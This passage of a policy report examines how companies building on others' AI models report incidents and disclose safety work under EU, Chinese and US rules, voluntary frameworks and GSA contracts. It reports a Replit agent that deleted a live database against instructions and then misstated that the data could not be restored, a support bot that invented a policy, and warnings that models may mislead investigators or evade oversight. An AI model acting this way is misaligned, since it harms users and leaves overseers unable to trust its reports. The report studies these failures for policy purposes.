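Far fewer of these rules apply to the hospital's 1,200 appointments. If the failure happened today, in December 2026, the duties would be roughly as follows.

| Who might be told | Who would report | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital group | The invented company | Yes, if the cancellations count as a personal data breach; otherwise it depends on the contract |
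| The data-protection authority | The hospital group, within 72 hours | Perhaps |
| The national cybersecurity authority | The hospital group, with a first warning within 24 hours | Only if the disruption was severe |
| The national AI authority | The invented company | No |
| The EU's AI Office | The model's developer | No, unless serious harm follows and the model poses systemic risk |
| California or New York | The model's developer | No |
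| The model's developer | The invented company | No, unless the contract says so |
| The press or an incident database | Anyone | No |

The data-protection duty is uncertain. EU law defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The agent altered patients' records by accident, but it used a permission the hospital had given it, so the hospital's lawyers could argue there was no breach of security. A breach would also require the hospital to tell the patients if the risk to them is high. It will have to contact them anyway to rebook.

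The cybersecurity duty comes from the EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers large health-care providers. It applies only to significant incidents, such as those that cause or could cause severe disruption to services. The provider must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Suppose the hospital group had 60,000 appointments over the two weeks in question, so that the 1,200 the agent cancelled were 2% of the total. The disruption would probably not be severe if the cancellations were spread evenly, but it probably would be if they were all at one cancer clinic.

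Article 73 would not apply to the booking agent even after December 2027, because the agent is not high-risk. Annex III lists deciding who is entitled to public health care and ranking emergency patients as high-risk uses, and the agent does neither. Article 73 would still not apply if a patient died after missing a heart check. If the same software ranked emergency patients, the company would have ten days to report the death.

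If the rented model poses systemic risk, however, its developer might have to report a patient's death to the AI Office without undue delay, but nobody has to tell the developer about the death. SB 53 has a similar gap. It doesn't define loss of control, and a misread reminder probably doesn't qualify. If it did, California would rely on a report from a company that might never learn of the death.

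If the same failure happened at an American hospital, even fewer people would have to be told. Merken and Scarcella list the general laws that might apply. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states have laws on exposed personal data, and federal laws add duties for health care and finance. The agent exposed nobody's data, so most of these laws would not require anything. The hospital might have to rely on its contract for notice, as some US agencies do with clauses that require it within 72 hours.

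### Three failures that became public

Several integrators' failures have become public even though the law did not require the companies to report them. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they changed computers. One wrote to customer support, where a bot signing as "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy. Users complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they had cancelled. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, apologised and confirmed that the answer had come from an AI support bot.

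In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin posted screenshots of the exchange, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Wei and Heim list what appears to be the same event, but describe it as the deletion of all of a company's code. Small errors like this are easy to make when a record depends on press reports.

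A third case was a near miss. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the recruitment site that Paradox.ai runs for McDonald's, where a chatbot interviews applicants. They got into an old test account with "123456" as both username and password, and a second flaw gave them access to as many as 64 million records. Paradox.ai fixed both flaws quickly after the researchers reported them and said that no other outsider had used the account. The flaws were in ordinary software around the chatbot, so tests of the model would not have found them.

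In each case, an outsider could see the failure and had a reason to publish it. If the invented company's refund agent pays the wrong person $40, only the bank and perhaps one customer will know. The best-known cases therefore probably over-represent products sold directly to the public, compared with software that companies run for other companies.

### How the databases collect cases

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news story. Editors check the submissions and group reports of the same event under one incident number. Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society, and that databases of this kind often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat. An article about the hospital might mention the 1,200 cancellations but not the model version or the missing limit.

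The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort reports from the same database by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. This makes trends easier to see, but the tracker is not an independent sample, so adding its total to the database's would count the same events twice.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software collects news articles, groups those about the same event, and labels the event an incident, a hazard or something else. One entry, *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, records an agreement between the Korean company and a university research centre to develop AI for military command. The agreement is labelled a hazard because, according to the AI-generated explanation, there is no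 sign of harm but military AI could plausibly cause harm later.

The label follows the OECD's definition of a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Such entries might be useful as early warnings, but a signed contract is very different from a near miss in a working product, and by the same reasoning almost any contract for military AI could be a hazard. If a researcher counted every entry as a failure, Naver would look less safe because it had announced a partnership.

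No one appears to have published a figure for the share of cases that involve integrators. The AI Incident Database records an alleged developer and an alleged deployer for each case, so an analyst could count the deployers that are not frontier developers. But that count would be a poor measure of integrators' involvement, because the database also treats a fraudster who clones someone's voice as a deployer. Gao and colleagues sorted the database's cases by type of failure, which does not show what kind of company was responsible.

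### Why press counts cannot give rates

The incident databases cannot be used to calculate an incident rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of times people used the system. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025), a research group at Georgetown University, the databases rely primarily on news stories and other public reports, so they contain only failures that became public. They also do not record how often people used the systems.

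The number of recorded cases is roughly the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the share of failures that become public. Suppose a well-known chatbot has 10 million conversations a year and fails in 0.1% of them. If one in 1,000 of those 10,000 failures becomes public, the database gains ten cases. A little-known booking agent has 200,000 conversations and fails in 2% of them, but only one of those 4,000 failures becomes public. The chatbot has ten times as many recorded cases, although the booking agent's failure rate is 20 times as high.

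Trends are just as hard to interpret. If journalists become twice as interested in AI failures, the number of recorded incidents may double even though the products haven't changed. A fall could mean safer products, less press interest or more confidentiality clauses.

A single well-documented press case is still useful because it proves that a type of failure can happen, and an integrator can turn it into a test. After the Cursor case, for example, the invented company could ask its support assistants about policies that do not exist. To calculate a failure rate, it would need its own records, because newspaper archives don't contain the necessary figures. If the booking agent handled 60,000 appointments and wrongly cancelled 1,200, its failure rate was 2%.

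### Proposals for better reporting

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They describe seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make, such as who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporting is mandatory and what happens afterwards. The most important choice is the system's purpose. A system can help companies learn from failures or hold them accountable, but it rarely does both well, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to say as little as possible.

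Aviation separates the two purposes. NASA runs the voluntary reporting system for aviation safety on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. NASA cannot punish airlines, and it can promise anonymity and some protection from penalties. In an AI version, the hospital and the invented company could send confidential accounts of the 1,200 cancellations to a body without enforcement powers, while a regulator received mandatory reports of serious injuries. The disadvantage is that the regulator might not learn of a dangerous product until someone is hurt.

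Pesticide incident reporting is a closer comparison for integrators, because the harm can occur far from the manufacturer. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and state governments report or share data. Wei and Heim argue that information about AI failures may be as dispersed, so a good system might need separate channels for users, employees and companies at different points in the supply chain.

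Matias and Zhang reach a similar conclusion in a memo on New York's law. Because developers of open-weight models cannot observe what happens after a download, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone involved in deployment. In the hospital example, the hospital would report the missed appointments, the invented company would report the faulty instruction or version, and the developer would report any similar complaints from other customers. Together, these reports could reveal a problem that none of the three could identify alone.

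Having more reporters also creates more work, and a small integrator may not have the staff to write reports. Three reports on one event could also be mistaken for three incidents unless they share a number. Matias and Zhang therefore call for common standards and for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They also want strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. They warn that models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for achieving a result, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If they are right, an investigator should rely on the hospital's calendar records more than on the agent's own explanation.

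GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, concentrates on frontier developers. It recommends that they report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also recommends that regulators specify the data that developers must preserve, and check that they fix the faults and share the lessons. These changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but not the hospital's booking agent unless lawmakers extended them to integrators.

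In October 2026 three US agencies issued voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, even if nobody outside is affected, and a near miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Two bills in Congress would make some reporting mandatory. One, described by PYMNTS, would give AI companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model trying to evade human oversight. The other, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has four reporting triggers, three of which apply even if no harm has occurred, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

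Near-miss reports can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, but they can also overwhelm the people who read them. Suppose the bank's payment system blocks three refunds a day because the refund agent asked for more than its limit. Reporting each one would produce 1,095 reports a year from one agent, nearly all of them showing that the limit worked. The company could instead report a monthly total and write a full account only when a second safeguard failed or the number rose sharply.

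GovAI would also test safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. Companies could misuse a report to avoid liability, and an injured patient could lose the evidence needed for a claim. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting only the report. A patient's lawyer could still demand the booking agent's logs, but could not use the company's own analysis of what went wrong against it.

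## What integrators disclose in filings, registers and voluntary reports

Integrators also describe their safety work when nothing has gone wrong. China requires some of them to file documents before launching a product, and the EU will require some to enter their systems in a public register. Dozens of organisations have answered a voluntary OECD questionnaire, and listed companies describe AI risks to their investors. Most of these documents describe what a company intends to do, and few report how well its products perform. China's filings depend on tests with numerical pass marks, but the scores are not public.

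### China's filings and registrations

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), providers must file through their local cyberspace authority if their service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". In practice, these terms cover most public chatbots and image generators. The Measures exempt companies that use generative AI only internally, so a bank could use a language model to sort customer emails without filing.

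A company that offers the public its own model has to file it by sending the local authority a safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its test questions. The local authority reviews these and passes the case to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If a company's application directly calls a model that someone else has filed, the company only has to register the application locally, which is quicker because the model has already been tested. If the invented company offered a patient chatbot in Shanghai through Alibaba's API, it would probably register it. If it fine-tuned the model first, it would probably have to file the result as a new model.

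The tests come from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 and later developed into a national standard. The 2024 version set these pass marks:

| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
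| Answers to questions about 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Ordinary questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test catches models that pass the others by refusing everything. A model can still pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The refusal samples are small, so a model that refuses exactly 95% of 300 questions could have a true refusal rate from about 92% to 97%.

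Passing the filing tests is only partial evidence of safety as a hospital or bank would define it. The list of risks starts with political content, such as text that undermines state power, followed by discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers. An integrator that registers an application relies mainly on the filed model's tests, which do not cover the rest of the integrator's product.

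The system requires public products to display the name and filing number of the model they use. American integrators have no settled practice on this. Under such a rule, Anysphere would have had to name Kimi when it launched Composer 2.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives official totals of 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025. The regulator announced another 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports 72 and 49 for March and April. If no company has withdrawn, the totals are now 868 filings and 530 registrations. Registrations, which cover applications built on other companies' models, are a growing share of the list. They made up 26% of entries up to the end of 2024, 43% of those added in 2025 and 44% of those added in the first four months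 of 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) attributes 30% of the country's filed models to Beijing.

The lists probably omit many products. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly survey, reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is ten times the number of filings and registrations combined. But some of these products may have broken rules other than the filing requirements, so the figure does not measure how many companies failed to file.

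### The EU register of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act sets up a public database of stand-alone high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must enter its own details, the system's purpose, a short description of the system's data and how it works, the declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and usually the instructions for use. Public bodies that deploy such a system must also register their use of it. Providers do not have to register yet, because the requirement depends on the high-risk classification, which the EU has postponed to December 2027.

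| | Filing in China | Registration in China | EU register |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A generative model offered to the public | An application that calls a filed model | A stand-alone high-risk system |
| Who checks the entry first | The local authority, then the national regulator | The local authority | Nobody |
| Evidence of performance | Tests with fixed pass marks | Mainly the filed model's tests | Accuracy that the provider measured and declared |
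| What the public can read | The names of the service and company, and a number | Much the same, for the application | The purpose, description and usually the instructions |

The EU register and China's filing system would cover different products from the invented company's range. Its tool for ranking nurses' job applications would appear in the EU register because of what it decides, but would not need a Chinese filing if a hospital used it only internally. The chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments would need a Chinese filing because China regulates what it might tell the public. It would not appear in the EU register because the EU does not class it as high-risk. The dosing tool would appear in neither, since the EU register leaves out AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

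Customers may eventually learn more from the EU register than from the Chinese lists. The Act requires instructions for use to include the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, so a hospital could compare the figures for two ranking tools before buying one. But each provider chooses the measure and the test data, and will probably choose those that suit its own product.

### Who reports under the Hiroshima process

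The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit in Japan in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited organisations to report how they follow the code. The first questionnaire had 39 open questions in seven sections, on topics from risk assessment to watermarks. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so an organisation that answers untruthfully risks its reputation. However, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers.

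The OECD released a simpler version in May 2026. By 30 November, 35 organisations had published reports in the new round, and 31 of them are not frontier developers:

- France: Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, RATP and Zaion
- Japan: Cognisant, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten and Ubie
- Canada: Cohere, League, OpenText and TELUS
- United States: Felaris Global, Salesforce and SUHUL
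- South Korea: By My Side Labs and Fayston Preparatory School
- Elsewhere: Criteo (Luxembourg), Data Privacy and AI (Germany), Infosys (India) and MGOIT (Romania)

Not all of these are integrators. RATP runs public transport in Paris, Fayston is a school, and Cohere trains its own general-purpose models.

More organisations have promised a report than have delivered one. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 that had pledged, by the time the new version launched, to use it. OECD (2026) named most of them and encouraged them to report by 1 September. About 20 of those named had reported by the end of November. Capgemini, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not, although SoftBank had reported in the first round.

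### What four Japanese companies reported

Four reports from 2025 show how integrators and smaller developers answered the original questions. Two of the companies, Rakuten and NEC, have since published new reports.

The companies mostly describe procedures when they report on testing. The strictest rule appears in the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) from ABEJA, a Tokyo company that publishes its own language model. ABEJA requires its legal team to assess the risks before development starts, and it releases only systems that pass predefined tests. The report doesn't name the tests or give the pass marks, so a customer cannot tell how hard the tests are to pass.

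Rakuten's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the few disclosures that include a number. Rakuten assessed the risks of 48 uses of AI between January and March 2025. It does not state how many it changed or rejected, which would be better evidence that the assessments have an effect. Rakuten also tests security before release, and its quality-control department runs a separate check.

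The electronics and IT company NEC reports red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, and "independent external testing". The second term is weaker than it sounds, because NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the testers may come from NEC itself or another company in the group, as long as they do not belong to the project. NEC adds that outsiders do assess the security of its generative AI. Before shipping a product, it uses CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software security flaws, such as one that exposes a database. CVSS does not measure how often an assistant gives a wrong answer.

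Preferred Networks, which develops the PLaMo language models, was the most candid about what it had not done. It wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it was "considering implementing red team testing" for its language models, but elsewhere in the report that it conducts such tests "as necessary". The two answers may refer to different products, but a customer who read only one would get the wrong impression. The company does not disclose test results unless a contract requires it.

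The companies differ more in how they handle incidents. NEC explains problems to the customer concerned and says that these are "Not publicly shared". Rakuten has a response team that works with ministries, the police and security organisations, and exchanges information about AI risks with Japan's AI Safety Institute. ABEJA promised to post incidents in the public repository where people download its model. Preferred Networks said it had not experienced any incident involving advanced AI. That could mean its systems rarely fail, it has few users, or it counts only serious failures as incidents. None of the four companies gives a definition of an incident that would let a reader tell which.

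Companies gave the least detail about how they choose models, partly because the original questionnaire did not ask about it. Rakuten volunteered that it adopts outside generative models only if they meet its security requirements, but it did not list those requirements. Less than a year later it released the model in which developers found the name of DeepSeek V3, and nobody outside the company could check whether that choice met the requirements. ABEJA and Preferred Networks instead link to descriptions of the data used to build their own models. ABEJA also claims that using an enormous volume of training data prevents its models' output from resembling that data. This is a weak safeguard, because large models can still reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data.

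Large service companies outside Japan give similar answers. Infosys' December 2025 *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* report describes automated and manual red teaming, and a mandatory impact and risk assessment for every use of AI.

### How much the reports can prove

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the first 24 HAIP reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. It also drew on a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. It found that most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and that few gave figures such as error rates. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. This made even answers to the same question hard to compare.

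Integrators often could not answer questions about training data because their model suppliers had not given them the information. Some thought the framework was a forum for model developers and not meant for them. Bogen and colleagues still found the exercise useful inside companies, which had to work out who was responsible for what and where their policies had gaps, and this benefit does not depend on anyone else reading the report.

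The new questionnaire, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, addresses some of these complaints. It lets a company identify itself as a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, and marks which questions suit each role. An integrator would normally choose application developer. It also covers who can approve a release and what evidence they need, whether outside testers take part, and how the company assesses agents that use tools or interact with other agents. Companies now answer many of the questions by ticking boxes.

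Tick-boxes make reports easier for a small company to write and for readers to compare, but they can also hide large differences. One company might tick "internal red teaming" after two engineers spend an afternoon on it, and another after a six-month programme. The form has a space for the metrics a company uses, but its questions on testing are about methods and decisions, not results.

The invented company could truthfully answer the testing question by writing that it tests all AI systems before release. It could also write that it ran 3,000 test conversations on the current version of the bank's assistant, found nine serious failures, fixed them, and found two more when it repeated the tests. Only the second answer would help another bank decide whether to buy the product, but companies seldom volunteer such detail, partly because it looks worse.

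The gap between policy and practice extends beyond the Hiroshima reports. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a study of corporate disclosure worldwide, found that many companies publish AI strategies but that it is less clear how they put them into practice. It also found limited policies on training data and on controls over third-party data, both of which integrators depend on.

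### Safety policies at Naver, G42 and Cohere

A few regional companies have published safety policies like those usual among frontier developers. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to set out when a model's risks would be intolerable. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published policies, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

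Naver published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, before the government removed the company from its national AI project. The framework covers the risks of people losing control of an AI system and of people misusing one. Naver commits to evaluating its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their capability, roughly estimated from computing power, has grown sixfold. It then weighs a system's purpose against how much protection it needs. Depending on the result, Naver may release the system and monitor it, limit it to authorised users, or withhold it until it has better safeguards.

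In principle, an outsider could easily check some of these commitments by asking for the last four quarterly evaluations, but the policy does not commit Naver to publishing them. The sixfold trigger is also a crude measure for an integrator, because it could miss the added risk from new tools.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. The framework focuses on biological threats and cyberattacks, and sets capability thresholds for both. Each threshold has two sets of matching protection levels, one for releasing a model and one for guarding its weights against theft. G42 commits to restricting a model's release or pausing further development if it cannot provide the protection the model needs. A board that includes senior risk and legal staff oversees the policy.

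The policy allows G42 to rely on other developers' tests. If one of its models performs worse on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be clearly below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a smaller developer a lot of expensive work. The presumption is reasonable for abilities such as designing a pathogen, where a weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous, but not for refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken them while leaving benchmark scores almost unchanged.

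Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its policy from the same month differs in focusing more on harms its customers are likely to encounter, such as insecure code or biased decisions, than on extreme capabilities. Those harms are closer to an integrator's own risks, but this focus makes it harder to say in advance what result would stop a release.

All three policies deal mainly with models the companies develop. Naver's can apply to models far smaller than those covered by the American laws. By the usual formula, a 32-billion-parameter model would reach their threshold of 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 520 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as DeepSeek V3 used. None of the policies would help the invented company decide how large a refund its agent may make. The company could still borrow their structure and write down, for example, that it will not release a fine-tuned model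 that answers more than 5% of harmful test requests, and that it will run a new evaluation whenever it adds a tool.

### Risk statements for investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about the main risks of owning their shares. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies had disclosed at least one material AI risk that year, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to their reputation, which 38% mentioned, while 20% mentioned cybersecurity. The S&P 500 is made up of large American companies, so these figures cover few small integrators.

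Many companies adopted AI in those two years, and lawyers tend to add a risk to one client's report after seeing it in others. American law also gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if they gave meaningful warnings, so they have good reason to mention every risk they can think of. The sixfold rise therefore does not show a sixfold increase in the danger of AI products or in companies' care.

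Salesforce, for example, a large integrator that sells business software with AI agents, has warned in its annual reports that AI in its products can raise social and ethical issues that harm its reputation or make it liable. Accenture, a consulting company and also a large integrator, has warned that poor AI practices, whether its own or those of other companies, could have unintended consequences, and that algorithms may be flawed or rely on biased data. Accenture's warning describes an integrator's position more accurately because it covers faults that may lie with a supplier. But neither warning includes how often the products fail, which base models they run on or what tests they passed, so customers can't use the warnings to distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

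Companies also select risks for these statements by how much they matter to investors, not by how much they could harm other people. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and investors mostly care about money. Suppose the booking agent's 1,200 wrongly cancelled appointments cost the invented company $50 each to put right. That would be $60,000, or 0.02% of its annual revenue, which is far too little to matter to most investors, even if some of the patients had missed cancer checks. Conversely, a new competitor with a cheaper model could be highly material without affecting anyone's safety.

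The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews each listed company's reports at least once every three years, but its staff examine the disclosures and do not test the products. It can act when a company makes a specific claim that is false. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about its AI. Presto had not disclosed that another company owned and operated the speech technology in its early units. It later claimed that its own version removed the need for staff to take orders, although most orders still required human help. The SEC could check these claims against Presto's records because they concerned the product's origin and performance, but it would have had much less to check if Presto had written only that its AI might not work as intended.

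## What government buyers require of integrators

Large customers can insist on details that companies leave out of reports to investors. No American statute requires the invented company to tell anyone that a model update has weakened its product's safeguards. Since 19 October 2026, new contracts from the US General Services Administration (GSA) have required such disclosure when the product handles government data.

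### How a contract creates a safety duty

A company accepts a duty by contract when it sells to the government, so no legislature has to define an AI incident or set a compute threshold first. If the company fails to meet that duty, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or claim its costs. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while hiding a serious breach may also owe three times the government's loss.

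The agency has a contract only with the company it pays, the prime contractor, and normally can't enforce it against the developer of the model inside the product. A flow-down clause addresses this by requiring the prime contractor to put certain duties into its contracts with suppliers, who may have to pass them on to their own suppliers.

The invented company's agent searches a federal agency's software for security flaws. It runs on the rented model, so the agency's source code goes to the developer's servers, which may be in a cloud company's data centre. If the agency wants nobody to train a model on its code, it needs a promise from the invented company, which needs the same promise from the developer, which needs it from the cloud company. If the developer then trains on the code anyway, the agency can claim against the invented company, which can claim against the developer. The arrangement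 fails if any supplier refuses to sign.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, began as a draft in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning those developed and produced in the United States. It banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. If another company owned or ran the AI system, the contractor was responsible for that company's compliance.

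This ban was broader than the House committees' later proposal on Chinese models because it would also have excluded French and Korean ones. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, objected that contractors often cannot verify where an open-source model was developed. It argued that the rule would in effect have stopped contractors from selling any product containing an open-source model.

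The March draft would also have removed some safeguards. It gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose, and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or model owner's "discretionary policies". An integrator would probably have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy, but nobody would have had to retrain a model, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a law firm's summary, notes that the draft came after an order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes".

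GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, another law firm's summary, reports that the new draft limited the government's licence to the work defined in the contract. The draft also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models under American jurisdiction and control. The clause now applied only where a language model would process government data, with exceptions for incidental uses and for common commercial products such as word processors.

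The June draft gave separate duties to the model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Crowell & Moring explain that each role had its own companion clause, and that the prime contractor had to work out which roles each supplier filled. The invented company rents its model from a developer that also hosts it, so that developer would have needed at least two of these clauses. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties could apply to companies that were not party to the government's contract.

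GSA received more than 75 comments and issued the final text of the clause in late September, in an update to its memo RGO-2026-01. It used a class deviation, which changes its buying rules before formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, can also add the clause to existing contracts.

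The final text dropped the four roles and passes duties down to subcontractors according to the work each one does. A company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data itself. The chip company Nvidia had asked for something similar in its comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

### What the final clause requires

The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and receives or produces government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, that includes chatbots, agents and document tools. For the invented company's security agent, the main duties might work like this:

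| Duty | Standard in the final text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report breaches of the clause | Material violations, within 72 hours | An engineer has copied the agency's code into an unapproved AI tool |
| Report a weaker product | Material changes that materially increase bias, reduce safeguards, or degrade performance or truthfulness, within seven calendar days | After a model update, the agent misses twice as many flaws |
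| Vet subcontractors | Best efforts | The company checks whether the developer trains on customers' data, and records the answer |
| Help the agency to comply | Guidance, documents and technical means, where compliance depends on how someone sets up the model | The company explains which setting stops the agent from sending code elsewhere |
| Give accurate answers | Reasonable efforts, including admitting uncertainty | The agent labels a suspected flaw as suspected |

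The seven-day duty goes further than the incident laws in California and New York, because a company must report a weakened safeguard even if nobody has been harmed and the model is small. It also applies to the company that can see the change in the finished product.

In both drafts, the seven-day reporting period started when the contractor identified the change. If the final clause works the same way, the contractor's testing schedule determines how soon the agency learns of a harmful update. A contractor that tests every week would report one within 14 days. One that tests every 13 weeks could take 14 weeks, and one that never tests might have nothing to report. An agency that wants early warning should write a testing schedule into its order.

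The company also has to decide when a drop in its test results is real. Suppose the agent found 80 of 100 planted flaws before an update and 71 of a different 100 afterwards. Chance could easily explain that gap, but it would be a very unlikely explanation if the figures were 800 and 710 out of 1,000. A company with a small test set could honestly tell the agency that it had not identified a decline.

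#### The government's own tests

The agency can run its own automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and it can suspend use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems.

Under the March draft, the government would test the system as configured for its own users, so the test would cover the integrator's work as well as the base model. The government would not have to show the contractor its benchmarks. Secret benchmarks stop a company from tuning its product to the test, but they also make a wrong result hard to challenge. The June draft eased this problem by requiring the government to explain any finding that a contractor had broken the "unbiased AI principles".

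Those principles came from a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. The final clause removed most of them, although the government can still request documents about them. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. Without an agreed definition of failure, a bias test is harder for an integrator to prepare for than a test of whether its agent finds security flaws.

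#### Who may read the data

Protecting government data can make misuse harder to detect. The June draft required controls to stop the contractor's staff and outside companies from viewing the data during normal operations. But developers sometimes have staff read flagged conversations to check whether someone is using a model for an attack. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition asked whether the draft would forbid human review for safety, abuse or quality.

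The final text lets security, support, maintenance and hosting providers access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That should allow an engineer to investigate a security alert. It is less certain whether a developer may routinely read conversations to look for misuse, so the invented company should settle this with the agency before the agent starts work.

### Why fully open models are treated differently

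The final clause contains rules on the origin, ownership and foreign control of models. Prime contractors must pass these rules down for open-weight models but not for a "fully open model", whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and datasets, including training and testing data. The OLMo models come close to this description, but most well-known downloadable models do not.

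These definitions suggest a reason for the difference. The agency or an outside expert can check a fully open model's data and code for problems, so the agency needs the supplier's promise less. It would be hard to tell from the weights alone why, for example, some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The argument is weaker in practice. A training set may contain trillions of tokens, and few buyers have the staff or computers to search it for a hidden instruction. The foreign-control rules concern who owns or controls the developer, and publishing the data does not change that. The developer of a fully open model is also no easier to find or sue than the developer of an open-weight one.

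The exception probably matters most when another company hosts the model, because the rules can flow down only to a subcontractor that handles government data:

| How the invented company gets its model | Who else handles the agency's data | Must the foreign-control rules flow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a closed model | The developer and perhaps its cloud partner | Yes |
| Uses an open-weight model at a hosting company | The hosting company | Yes |
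| Uses a fully open model at a hosting company | The hosting company | No |
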